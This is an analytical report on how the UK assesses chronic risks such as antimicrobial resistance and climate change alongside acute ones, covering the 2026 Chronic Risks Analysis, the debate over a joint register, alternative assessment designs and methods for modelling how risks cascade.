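Strains resistant to antimicrobials can arrive from abroad, so the UK could go on cutting its own use of these drugs and still face more resistant infections. Antimicrobial use in UK livestock has dropped by 59% since 2014, but estimated use in livestock worldwide rose by 58% between 2010 and 2020.

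The register's pandemic scenario gives the share of people who would fall ill, go to hospital or die, but the entry on antimicrobial resistance does not. One of the entry's possible futures is a good one, in which the rest of the world follows the UK in curbing antimicrobial use. A hospital manager could use the entry to decide which developments to watch, but not to work out how many extra beds to provide by 2035. Its one large figure for the future is an estimate that resistance could cost a cumulative $100 trillion by 2050, and it does not give the UK's share.

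### The workshop exercise

The CRA also contains an exercise that organisations can use to turn the entries into plans. The UK government recommends doing it over several sessions with a mixed group of experts from the organisation.

The group first picks several chronic risks, either at random, which may reveal connections that nobody would have looked for, or by choosing those that matter most to its work. It then writes short scenarios in which the risks combine to affect the organisation, and keeps the most challenging one. The government's example combines cyber threats, AI and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few people have the right skills, so many firms remain exposed.

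Next, the group uses a diagram of rings called a futures wheel to follow the scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. The first ring covers direct consequences after two to three years, the second covers the effects of those consequences after three to five years, and the third covers further effects after 5 to 20 years. In the first ring, participants consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental effects so that they do not overlook a whole category.

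A group might take the government's ransomware example further than the government does. Within three years, insurers refuse to cover firms that have too few security staff. Within five, small firms move their systems to a few large cloud providers. Some time in the following 15 years, a fault at one provider stops thousands of firms from working on the same day. The group would then have gone from three chronic risks to an acute one without asking how likely any step was.

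The group now lists possible responses under five headings:

- mitigate: what to change now to reduce the impact
- adapt: what to change in order to cope with it
- exploit: what to take advantage of
- continue: what to keep doing regardless
- terminate: what to start closing down

Finally, it chooses its top three, considers their cost and how to measure success, and tests them with the people they would affect. The government advises organisations to repeat the exercise with different risks. The 25 entries give 2,300 combinations of three, so organisations can only try a sample.

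Ignoring likelihood helps people take unfamiliar dangers seriously, and the guidance encourages them not to reject anything as too improbable at the start. But the group later keeps only its most challenging scenario and has to choose three priorities with no estimate of how likely that scenario is, so it could spend a lot of money on something dramatic but remote. Measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as tested backups, are safer choices.

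The exercise may have influenced professional training. The Workforce Development Trust's *Lead the identification and management of systemic and chronic risks* (2026) is an occupational standard for senior staff, including the chairs of local resilience forums, and uses the same five headings. It sets out what these people should be able to do, so it is not evidence that they have done it. The UK Government also promised guidance on using the CRA in local risk assessments.

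### What the analysis leaves out

The CRA does not score risks for likelihood or impact, or rank them by severity. Officials identify the risks with the most links to others, but a risk with many links is not necessarily the most harmful. Readers cannot use the figures in the entries to rank the risks or divide a budget between them, because the figures measure different things. The £7.1 billion for foodborne disease is the estimated cost of pain, grief and suffering, the £70 million a year for bovine tuberculosis is the cost to the government, and the $100 trillion for antimicrobial resistance is a total over decades.

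The UK government describes the mitigations in the CRA as examples of what people have done or are doing, and warns that they may not be current policy. The entries also contain little information about whether the measures are enough. The climate change entry, for instance, includes the £5.2 billion of investment in flood defences but not the number of properties that would still be at risk afterwards.

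Some of the evidence was probably out of date from the start. The climate entry says that 5.5 million homes and businesses in the UK are at risk of flooding. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan uses the Environment Agency's newer figure of 6.3 million for England alone.

Officials call the CRA a "snapshot in time" and do not promise to keep all of its entries up to date. In the foreword, Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, wrote that each risk was evolving "every hour, every day", and that the government planned a new analysis before the end of this Parliament. That Parliament, elected in July 2024, can sit for five years, so the second edition could come as much as four years after the first. By contrast, officials update the NSRA several times a year. Four years is a long time for cyber threats or AI, though not for bovine tuberculosis. The new analysis is also less certain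 than it was, because the Starmer government, which planned it, left office in 2026, according to an official banner on the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), and its successor does not have to keep to the plan.

### How chronic risks get back into the register

Updates to the acute register partly make up for this, because risk owners have to show how chronic risks affect acute events. The rule was weaker in October 2025, when Jarvis (2025) said in *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, that policy makers were "encouraged to consider" what chronic risks might mean for their areas. In March 2026, Jarvis told Parliament that risk owners "must also evidence" the links between chronic risks and acute events. The UK government added AI to the examples in its July guide to the register.

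Little is public about how owners meet this duty. The government does not explain, in either the ministerial answers or the guide, what counts as evidence or how it should change a score. An owner could presumably raise a risk's likelihood or impact score, or rewrite the scenario.

A higher likelihood would often leave the score unchanged. Suppose a hazard has a 0.5% chance of happening this year, and climate change makes this chance grow by a tenth every year. The likelihood over five years is then 3.0% instead of 2.5%, and the score is 3 either way. If the chance starts at 1%, the same trend raises the five-year likelihood from 4.9% to 6.0% and the score from 3 to 4.

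The Health Security Risk Assessment is a public example of an acute assessment that takes account of a chronic risk. For each scenario, UKHSA analysts identified "drivers", the forces that will shape the risk over the next five years, and made assumptions about how each might develop in a bad case. Antimicrobial resistance is a key driver of two of the 22 risks: hospital outbreaks of invasive candidiasis (a fungal infection) and the spread of drug-resistant gonorrhoea. The analysts rated the impact of the candidiasis outbreaks as "limited" and of the spread of gonorrhoea as "minor", the two lowest ratings.

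These ratings capture only a small part of the harm from resistance. UKHSA notes that if antibiotics no longer worked, a viral outbreak could kill more people through secondary bacterial infections. However, it assesses nearly all its risks in isolation, so it gives this combination no separate score. NSRA risk owners could also understate the harm from a chronic risk if they consider it separately for each acute event and nobody adds up the results.

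Some links will also be much easier to demonstrate than others. The owner of a flood risk can cite the Environment Agency's projections for 2050. But the UK Government suggests that competition for critical minerals could lead to conflict, and so make an attack on a partner outside NATO more likely. The owner of that risk will have to rely mostly on judgement.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing the NSRA's methodology, including whether to consider multiple scenarios, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027. If each risk had several scenarios, the owner of a flood risk could describe one flood in today's climate and a worse one in a warmer climate. Planners could then see how much of the danger came from climate change, the chronic risk.

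## Should chronic risks share a register with acute ones?

Whether a country should assess acute and chronic risks together depends on the purpose of the assessment. Officials who score risks need events with a likelihood and an impact, such as floods and terrorist attacks. But ministers with limited budgets have to choose between flood defences and new antibiotics, even if the two risks aren't scored in the same way. The UK has tried both a joint register and separate documents since 2020, so there is some evidence about how each works.

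### How the split came about

Antimicrobial resistance and organised crime were on the 2020 version of the public matrix, but not on the 2017 version or the edition that followed 2020. In the 2020 version, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, antimicrobial resistance shares a square with surface water flooding, severe space weather and widespread public disorder. The three entries for organised crime share another square with cyber attacks and industrial action.

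The Cabinet Office commissioned the Academy to review the method in January 2021, a month after it published the 2020 register. The Academy consulted more than 130 stakeholders across departments, local resilience forums and other public bodies, and made 13 recommendations. Recommendation 2 was for the NSRA to focus mainly on acute risks and for chronic risks to go through a "separate but linked process". To link the two, the Academy wanted a cross-government study of how risks depend on one another.

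The number of people consulted is a poor guide to how many of them wanted a split. The Academy asked how they used the NSRA and what they needed from it, and many of them plan for emergencies. Emergency planners are more likely to notice that a chronic risk is hard to plan for than that it might be overlooked in a separate document. The government later called the review "semi-independent".

A House of Lords committee looked at the same assessment in the same year and reached a different conclusion in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee drew on 99 written submissions and 85 witnesses, and its members had read a restricted version of the NSRA. They agreed that the method did not suit chronic risks, but they wanted to keep those risks in the NSRA and change the method. They proposed that the NSRA look five years ahead, with a further assessment looking 15 years ahead for chronic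 risks, unlikely risks, the most significant risks and those whose timing nobody can predict.

In March 2022, ministers promised in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* to address chronic risks "separately from acute risks within the NSRA", using a method tailored to them. This could have meant a separate chapter in the same document, but officials removed chronic risks from the NSRA altogether, and the public register followed in August 2023.

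Antimicrobial resistance and organised crime lost their scores and ranks, but climate change and AI did not, because neither was among the 38 risks on the 2020 matrix. Some of the coverage nevertheless gave the impression that the government had removed climate change from a list. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) also named AI, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance as dropped risks.

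The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* said that removing chronic risks from the register made it important to assess them thoroughly and soon, looking 15 to 25 years ahead and including extreme cases. It did not ask the government to reverse the change. The CRA came out 23 months after the register, and until then the public did not have the linked process that was supposed to accompany the separation.

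### The case for separate assessments

The main technical argument for putting chronic risks in a separate register is that a continuing harm has no natural worst-case event. This is a good reason not to write the same kind of scenario for antimicrobial resistance as for a flood. But officials could still describe a different kind of worst case, such as the highest plausible number of deaths a year from resistant infections.

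The method also may not produce a useful worst case for a discrete event, the kind of risk it is meant to handle. The 2017 register had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and another for emerging infectious diseases, with up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and by 18 November 2021 it had caused 166,730 recorded deaths in the UK, according to the House of Lords committee. The influenza scenario had about the right scale, but the one for emerging infectious diseases was too low by a factor of more than 1,600.

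Supporters of separation also argue that scores for acute and chronic risks cannot be compared. Some people told the Academy that the 2019 process was like "comparing apples and oranges", but they were talking about assessing different risks in general, and the register still compares terrorist attacks with solar storms. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the overall impact score, then an average across several kinds of harm, was not meaningful. If he was right, removing chronic risks from the register would not solve the problem.

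Time also makes acute and chronic risks hard to compare. A register gives the deaths from one event and the chance of that event, whereas figures for a chronic risk usually give deaths per year. For some risks, simple arithmetic can make the two comparable. Antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, or 38,000 over five years if nothing changes. The pandemic scenario has 840,000 deaths and a 5–25% likelihood over the same period, so the expected number of deaths is between 42,000 and 210,000.

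On this measure, antimicrobial resistance belongs just below a pandemic and far above surface water flooding. The comparison is rough because the pandemic figure is for an unmitigated outbreak, whereas the resistance figure is for what happens despite doctors' efforts. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths extra spending would prevent, which is what a minister most needs to know. Some chronic risks, such as "challenges to international institutions", have no agreed harm to count. So the argument from comparability is right about some chronic risks and wrong about others, including one of the two that the government removed from the matrix.

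Emergency planners have a more practical reason for wanting a separate list. A fire service can rehearse its response to a warehouse fire but not to a gradual loss of working antibiotics. The Academy heard that chronic risks could cause confusion at local level. But it also heard that local planners found international and security risks difficult to use, and the government kept those in the register, so difficulty for local planners has evidently not been enough to exclude a risk.

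Planners also rely on individual events less than this argument implies. Officials take the common consequences of all the risks in the NSRA, such as casualties or loss of power, and estimate the largest plausible scale and duration of each. Departments use these estimates, called the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, to build capabilities that would help in many emergencies. Chronic risks can change these assumptions. For example, longer hospital stays for resistant infections leave fewer free beds when an emergency begins. Planners need to know about this reduced capacity, though they may not need a register entry on antimicrobial resistance.

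Besides planning, the Academy lists two other uses of the assessment, which are to give the government an overview of the risks facing the UK and to let it compare and prioritise them. Taking out chronic risks helps the planners, but it leaves the overview incomplete and means the government can't use the assessment to compare chronic risks with acute ones.

The last argument is that the two kinds of risk need different owners and tools. In practice, they often have the same owner. The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for both pandemics and antimicrobial resistance, and the environment department deals with both foot and mouth outbreaks and bovine tuberculosis. The tools do differ, because the Academy said that officials should monitor chronic risks over time and decide in advance which measurements will trigger intervention. The Environment Agency does roughly this in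 its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. It tracks sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward decisions on flood defences if the water rises faster than expected.

Trigger points are a strong argument for a separate method, because a likelihood score cannot replace them. The government has separated chronic risks from acute ones but has not clearly adopted trigger points. CRA entries have no regular heading for trigger points or for the department in charge.

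### The case for one register

People who favour a joint register worry most that a risk without a rank will lose attention, money and eventually its owner. The delay before the CRA appeared is some evidence for this, as is the release of a national security assessment of biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse. The MP Adrian Ramsay told the Commons that the government released it in January 2026, in redacted form, only after a freedom of information request from the environmental group Green Alliance (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th June 2026*, 2026). A public register with regular editions makes it harder to leave a subject out unnoticed.

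Still, the assessment did lead to further work. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has since commissioned a three-year research programme on early warning signs and on how damage to ecosystems could affect the UK's security. Antimicrobial resistance got its latest national action plan in 2024, when it was on neither a register nor a published list of chronic risks. Evidently, the government can act on a chronic risk without ranking it.

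A high rank also does not ensure that the government acts. Pandemic influenza had been in its top tier of security risks since 2010. In 2016 officials tested the country's plans in a large exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the plans were insufficient for a severe pandemic. The House of Lords committee found that the government had still not acted on the exercise's central lessons when Covid-19 arrived. One participant blamed the competing demands of the EU referendum and Brexit. The committee also found that the Treasury and other departments discouraged long-term spending on prevention, which moving a risk from one document to another would not change.

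Scoring a chronic risk badly may be worse than not scoring it. The 2020 matrix gave antimicrobial resistance a middling impact score, so anyone using the matrix to set priorities would have had little reason to treat resistance as urgent. Sir Patrick Vallance warned the House of Lords committee against using a risk's position on the matrix alone to decide how much attention it deserves. The argument about attention therefore holds only if a joint register's scores properly capture continuing harm, which the 2020 edition's scores did not.

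A joint register might also help people notice how chronic and acute risks interact. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments assess long-term risks as well as short-term ones and consider how they affect each other, though it didn't require them to put both in one register. The same recommendation (recommendation 3) also covered using a wider range of scenarios, analysing combined impacts and paying more attention to the country's capacity to cope.

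The UK's record suggests that a shared register would not be enough to show how risks connect. The 2019 NSRA covered both acute and chronic risks, but a House of Lords committee found that it dealt mainly with risks in isolation. Five years later, when the two kinds were in separate documents, another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, made much the same complaint. The Hazards Forum, an engineering and safety group, records that this committee was asked to consider how risks connect across sectors, countries and timeframes. The committee's November 2026 report warned that the country was not ready for a "polycrisis" of linked emergencies, according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026).

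Planners could miss links between chronic and acute risks under either arrangement, as the committee's findings on medicines illustrate. Raj (2026), in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, writes that the UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and that its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. This dependence built up gradually and does little harm in a normal year, but in a pandemic it could leave doctors short of drugs for the bacterial infections that often follow a virus. Pandemic planners need to know about it, and will find out only if someone has the job of looking for such connections. The remedies Raj lists from the report concern leadership, supply chains and compulsory exercises, and include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. None concerns the layout of the register.

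The government keeps the documents separate but connects them in other ways to address the problem of interactions. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described a digital version of the NSRA called the Risk and Insight Navigator, which lets officials analyse the connections between risks. Cabinet Office teams already had access, and officials were testing it for other departments. The government also cited the new CRA as progress on recommendation 3. It marked two of the Inquiry's ten recommendations as closed, but not recommendation 3.

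A year later the Cabinet Office said that people should use the CRA alongside the NSRA and the NRR, to plan for both immediate crises and the trends behind them. Risk owners' duty to show how chronic risks affect acute events links the two more firmly, because it doesn't depend on a planner choosing to read a second document. The duty could work well if expert panels reject assessments that leave out an important connection.

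Finally, events that become possible only after the five-year window fit neither list. A joint register with the same window would miss them too. The government could close this gap by giving either document a longer horizon.

The case for assessing acute and chronic risks with separate methods is stronger than the case for making separate decisions about them. Officials have good reasons to describe a flood differently from a slow loss of effective antibiotics. But those reasons don't justify giving ministers the results in different documents, published at different times, when both risks compete for the same money.

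### Other ways to design an assessment

The Academy's most radical proposal was to replace likelihood with preparedness. In Recommendation 13, it asked the government to try a matrix of impact against preparedness, starting with a single risk. Officials would collect data and map how risks depend on one another, then write several scenarios for each risk and assess the impact of each scenario. They would then judge separately how ready the country was for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power, and for those particular to one risk. The most urgent risks would be those with high impact and low preparedness.

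Chronic risks fit the Academy's matrix more easily than the present one, because nobody has to estimate the probability of something that is already happening. The Academy's matrix would also show progress, since a risk would move if the government built better defences against its effects. On the present matrix, the risk stays in much the same place if the scenario leaves those defences out.

Leaving likelihood out of the matrix could misdirect spending. Suppose two disasters would have the same impact and the country is equally unprepared for both, but one has a 20% chance of happening in the next five years and the other 0.5%. The matrix would show them in the same place. If the same sum would save 1,000 lives in either disaster, spending it on the first would be expected to save 200 lives, and spending it on the second would be expected to save five. The Academy accepted that likelihood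 would still matter for some risks, including natural hazards. It suggested adding likelihood back in some form, but did not investigate how.

Preparedness is also hard to measure. The Academy pointed to the Global Health Security Index as a possible model. The index scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies, and in 2019 it ranked the UK second in the world. After the first wave of Covid-19, the UK had the highest cumulative excess mortality in Europe, according to figures the House of Lords committee cites. Excess deaths depend on many things besides preparation, including when the virus arrived and how old the population is. But a government that had relied on the index would have rated the UK well prepared for pandemics on the matrix.

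The 2021 House of Lords committee and CLTR each proposed a more cautious version. The committee wanted a matrix of impact against vulnerability alongside the existing one. CLTR noted that the government was planning to look at vulnerability for chronic risks, and argued that it should do the same for acute ones. Officials would record what protection already existed, how well it worked and how fast the risk could change. CLTR also wanted the register to name the department or team responsible for each risk and each measure against it. These proposals keep the information about likelihood but make the document longer.

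The Academy and the Lords committee drew on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Two engineers, Kristen MacAskill and Jim Hall, recommended approaches of this kind to the committee and were also in the expert group that guided the Academy's review.

By July 2025 the UK Government had started work with the Academy on a pilot of the alternative approach, and was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on it. Separately, officials carry out a National Capabilities Assessment, which compares the country's preparations with the planning assumptions. The Cabinet Office says that the 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities and had a dedicated team to challenge the findings. The results are internal, since a published list of what the country cannot cope with would be useful to an attacker, as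 would a public matrix of impact against preparedness.

Another design keeps one list but assesses some risks over more than one period, as in the 15-year assessment that the Lords committee proposed. That longer assessment would cover both chronic risks that are getting worse and disasters that become possible only after the five-year window. Ministers could also see which risks were growing.

The drawback of longer timeframes is uncertainty. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team, told the House of Lords committee that they made it harder to know which direction a risk would take. In its reply, the UK Government agreed to look up to five years ahead where it could, but said that for malicious risks the uncertainty became unacceptable beyond two years. It did not take up the 15-year assessment. One compromise would be to describe possible futures over 15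 years without scoring them, which is close to what the CRA does for chronic risks. The public register has nothing comparable for acute risks.

The United States has used a long horizon for a small number of extreme risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for expert estimates of catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which it produced for the government. The report covers six risks: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

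This design puts dangers that strike without warning beside others that build up over decades, and covers a long enough period for both. This is possible partly because the list is so short. It includes only risks of global catastrophe, which excludes most of what the UK calls chronic risk, such as organised crime and bovine tuberculosis, and leaves local planners little to act on. Even climate change is included only for its abrupt and extreme forms, not for the steady damage it does each year.

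The risk researcher Ortwin Renn sorts risks by how governments need to manage them. His nine criteria include the familiar two, extent of damage and probability, as well as how long the damage lasts, whether it can be reversed, and the delay between cause and harm. From these he derives six classes with names from Greek mythology, which the House of Lords committee sets out.

| Class | What the risks have in common | Example |
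|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | High impact, uncertain probability | Floods, earthquakes |
| Pythia | Impact and probability both highly uncertain | Human interference in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain, but the damage is lasting, widespread and irreversible | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High impact and probability, but a long delay before the harm, so people worry little | Climate change |
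| Medusa | Low impact and probability, but the public is much more worried than experts are | Mobile phones and electromagnetic fields |

This scheme can include both floods and climate change without treating climate change as an event. Its classes are also more informative than "acute" and "chronic". Organic pollutants and climate change are both slow risks, but the main task for pollutants is to avoid irreversible damage, while for climate change it is to persuade people to act before most of the harm occurs.

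Officials could use a risk's class to decide how to deal with it, but they would still need some kind of ranking to decide which risk to deal with first. None of the examples involves an attacker, although malicious threats make up a large part of the UK register. The committee recommended that the government adopt the classes, perhaps under plainer names. Renn told its members that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of the system. The UK Government promised to give the idea "due consideration", but in 2023 it grouped the register by subject, such as terrorism, cyber and accidents.

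The UK's present system comes closest to a design that treats long-term trends as drivers of each acute risk. In 2022 the UK Government announced that the Government Office for Science would study how trends such as population ageing and climate change might affect the risks in the NSRA or create new ones. Risk owners now have a duty to consider such trends as a routine part of the assessment. A flood planner gets information on how climate change affects floods without having to read about the rest of the subject.

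Listing chronic risks only as drivers of acute ones leaves out harm that never leads to an emergency. Bovine tuberculosis, for example, does not make any acute risk much worse, so it would hardly appear in a list of drivers. That is a good reason to keep a separate account of chronic risks, even if every risk owner does the job well.

The Netherlands combines several of these designs. For the Dutch government-wide risk analysis of 2022, a network of research institutes placed scenarios from many fields on a single chart of likelihood and impact. They looked about five years ahead and also described longer-term developments. After the risk assessment, officials separately assess what capabilities the country would need to deal with the scenarios, so readers can see likelihood and preparedness separately. The method still depends on scenarios, however, so a harm with no clear beginning is as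 hard to chart as it is in the British system.

The UK could get much of the benefit of a joint register without going back to the 2020 matrix. Officials could keep their two methods and give ministers one short table with a row for each major risk, acute or chronic. It would show the harm expected over the next five years, the worst plausible harm over a longer period, how prepared the country is and which department is responsible. Some boxes would have to stay empty or hold a sentence instead of a number, but antimicrobial resistance and pandemics would be listed together again.

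## How risks cascade between the chronic and the acute

A table with one row for each risk does not show how the risks affect one another. A power failure can stop the water supply, and years of underinvestment can make the power failure more likely. To account for such links, officials have to find them and then estimate their strength, and the second step is much harder.

### How two risks can be related

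The Royal Academy of Engineering describes three relationships between hazards: triggering, amplification and compounding. It uses a separate term, "concurrent", for events that happen at the same time or in the same place, whether or not they are related.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering | One event directly sets off another | Heavy rain causes a landslide |
| Amplification | One risk changes conditions so that another becomes more likely or more harmful | Antimicrobial resistance makes an outbreak harder to treat |
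| Compounding | Two events coincide and do more harm together than the sum of each alone | A flood hits a town during a disease outbreak, and evacuees crowd into shelters |
| Mere coincidence | Two events happen at once, but the harm is only the sum of the two | Volcanic ash grounds flights in the week that swine fever reaches a pig farm |

A cascade is a series of events in which each triggers the next. In the Academy's example, severe weather causes a flood, the flood damages electricity equipment, and the resulting power cut disrupts communications.

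Each relationship needs a different remedy. A wall around a substation can stop a flood from causing a power cut. No such barrier will stop antimicrobial resistance from making outbreaks worse, so the remedy is to slow the resistance itself. Where events compound each other, spare capacity helps most. The amount of capacity can even determine whether two events compound each other or merely coincide. If a flood and a train crash happen on the same day in a county with plenty of ambulances, the total harm is the sum of what each would have caused alone. If the county has too few ambulances, some people die who would have lived if only one of the events had happened.

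Chronic risks usually amplify other risks, because they have no particular moment at which they could trigger one. The familiar example is climate change, which increases the risk of floods. The UK government gives less obvious examples in the CRA. A shortage of skilled agricultural workers could make contamination of the food supply more likely, and a shortage of technical staff leaves organisations open to cyber attacks.

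A chronic risk can amplify an acute one by raising its likelihood, its impact or both. Climate change makes severe weather more likely and more harmful, whereas antimicrobial resistance mainly makes outbreaks more harmful. Planners need to know which effect applies because the register scores likelihood and impact separately.

### Stresses and trigger events

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) offers a general model of how slow and fast processes combine to cause a crisis. The slow processes, called stresses, build up over years or decades and leave a system, such as the world economy, less able to recover from shocks. A trigger event, which takes days or months, then pushes the weakened system out of its normal state. The paper compares the system to a ball in a basin. Small shocks jostle the ball, but it rolls back to the bottom. Stresses make the basin shallower,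 so a smaller shock can knock the ball out.

The paper applies the model to the financial crisis of 2008–9. The stresses included a growing trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and the increasing exposure of large banks to one another. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a series of defaults. In a sounder system, the same collapse would probably have done much less damage.

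Stresses correspond roughly to chronic risks, and trigger events to acute ones. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024), which summarises the model, describes stresses as somewhat predictable because they move slowly. Trigger events are mostly random. A government may therefore learn more by watching how fragile a system is becoming than by trying to predict the next shock.

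A chronic risk can sometimes also trigger a crisis. The planet warms gradually, but the fraction of a degree that takes warming past a threshold may cause part of the climate system to shift abruptly to a new state.

Acute events can also deepen chronic problems. Lawrence and colleagues write that a financial crisis can add to the public and private debt that may have helped cause it, and that Covid-19 worsened social and economic inequality. In his foreword to the CRA, McFadden wrote that a long failure to address inequality had made the pandemic's effects worse. If both are right, the pandemic deepened the inequality that had worsened its effects, and left the country more vulnerable to the next pandemic.

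Crises in different systems can become connected in several ways. The systems may share a common stress, such as an ageing population, which puts pressure on hospitals and also shrinks the workforce. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system weakens another or sets off a crisis there. Systems can also feed back on each other, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which in turn makes the pandemic worse.

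The model is useful for organising a discussion, but it doesn't produce numbers. Nobody can measure the depth of the basin directly, and an analyst who looks back at a crisis can nearly always find some stress to blame. The model also requires both a stress and a trigger for a crisis, which seems too strong, since an eruption the size of Tambora could cause a crisis even in a healthy economy. The paper also notes that a stable system can do great harm without any crisis, as slavery did. The model is therefore little help with a steady harm such as bovine tuberculosis.

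### Matrices and network maps

The simplest way to record links is an interaction matrix, a grid with the same list of risks along the top and down the side. Each cell shows whether the risk in that row could trigger the risk in that column or make it more likely. The Academy describes one that researchers made for natural hazards in Guatemala, using published studies, civil protection bulletins, interviews, field visits and workshops. Taking part also led people to consider such links in their own organisations.

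The work of filling in a matrix grows quickly with the number of risks. The 95 entries in the 2026 register make 8,930 ordered pairs (95 × 94), and at ten minutes a pair, a panel would need almost 1,500 hours to consider them all. An empty cell can mean either that there is no link or that nobody looked for one. Because a matrix deals with two risks at a time, it also misses harm that occurs only when three things go wrong together.

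A network map shows the links as lines between points, which makes it easier to follow a failure through several steps. The points can be risks or physical assets, such as substations and telephone exchanges. An analyst who knows which assets depend on which can remove one from the map and see what else would stop working. If the map shows the dependencies correctly, this shows where failures would spread furthest.

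Analysts often don't know which links to draw. In 2020, researchers mapped the country's infrastructure for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government on long-term infrastructure needs. They modelled every failure of a single asset in the electricity and digital communications networks, whatever the cause, and followed its effects into water, rail and road. They also tested the networks under different patterns of electricity supply and demand in 2050. But they had too little data on how the networks depended on one another. According to the Academy, they had to create notional links, usually by assuming that an asset depended on others near it.

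This is a reasonable guess, since most sites probably get their power from somewhere close. But if a telephone exchange stands beside one substation and gets its electricity from another, the model would wrongly show it failing when the nearby substation fails and working when the substation that supplies it fails. Such errors might partly cancel out across the country, so the model could give a fair idea of how far failures tend to spread. It would be less reliable for identifying the sites most at risk, which was one of its purposes.

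Starting with one failed asset also leaves out disasters in which several things go wrong independently. These are hard to cover because there are so many possible combinations. A network of 1,000 assets has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million possible groups of three.

### What the government's map shows

The CRA's impact map is a network map of risks and vulnerabilities such as groups of people who might be harmed. The UK government used it to work out which chronic risks have the most direct links.

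| Finding | Chronic risk |
|---|---|
| Affects the most other risks and vulnerabilities | Challenges to international institutions |
| Affected by the most chronic risks | Terrorism, serious and organised crime, and the disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons |
| Most links in total | State threats |
| Joint second for links in total | Terrorism, cyber security and climate change |

International institutions affect so many other risks because countries need to cooperate on climate change, pollution, terrorism and the regulation of new technologies. State threats rank highest for total links, largely because they affect 11 acute risks, including biological and conventional military attacks on the UK.

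Some risks affect many others but are affected by few. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, and competition for critical minerals affects 14, yet only two chronic risks affect each of them. The UK government concludes that tackling other risks would do little about these two, and that they need their own measures. Many risks affect vulnerable persons and the collection of biological data, but these two affect few others. The government suggests that they may be the last stage of a cascade, and that it would be better to act on the earlier causes.

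These are sensible starting points, but the number of links does not measure their strength. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 840,000 people has a 10% chance of happening in five years, and a chronic risk raises that chance to 11%. This one weak link adds 8,400 expected deaths. Suppose another chronic risk is linked to eleven attacks, each of which has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 200 people, and that it doubles the chance of each attack. These eleven strong links add only 220 expected deaths in total, yet counting links would rank the second chronic risk far above the first.

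The count also depends on how finely officials divide the list. The register has three flood entries, so climate change could have one link to flooding or three. State threats may link to 11 acute risks partly because the register lists attacks on the UK, a NATO ally and a country outside NATO separately. A risk with only two incoming links could still depend heavily on both, so the government's conclusion about technology companies and critical minerals may be wrong.

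Even when a risk is strongly linked to others, tackling it may not be the best use of effort. The UK government calls challenges to international institutions a key risk to tackle because doing so would help with so many other risks. But one country has limited influence over those institutions, and the UK might achieve more by putting the same effort into a risk that has fewer links but that it can control.

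### Putting numbers on the links

A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the map. Each point is an event, with a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Analysts fill in the tables from data where they can, or otherwise from experts' estimates. They can then calculate the probability of any event or chain of events, and update all the probabilities when one event happens.

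The tables soon become too large to fill in properly. An event with three possible causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with eleven needs 2,048. No expert could sensibly estimate that many probabilities, so analysts simplify, usually by assuming that each cause acts separately. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, such as the one between inequality and pandemics. The usual solution is to give each year its own set of points, so that inequality in one year affects a pandemic in the next, but this makes the network larger still.

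Quantified models work best with plenty of data. The Met Office uses wind direction and traffic at different times of day to estimate the chance that strong winds will overturn vehicles. It also asks experts and local responders about circumstances that might make things worse, such as the Academy's example of large numbers of lorries parked at Dover because of a border closure. There are no comparable records for cyber attacks that cut off a city's water.

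**Example of a cyber attack that cuts the water supply.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists several new cyber scenarios in the 2026 register, including an attack on water infrastructure. Suppose, using invented figures, that such an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and, if it happens, a 10% chance of cutting the water supply. The chance of both in one year is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. Now suppose that a chronic trend, such as a growing shortage of security staff, doubles both the 2% and the 10%. More criminals attack because they expect to succeed, and more of the attacks do succeed.

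| | Attack in a year | Supply cut if attacked | Both in one year | Both in two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2 |
| Trend doubles attacks only | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Trend doubles success only | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Trend doubles both | 4% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3 |

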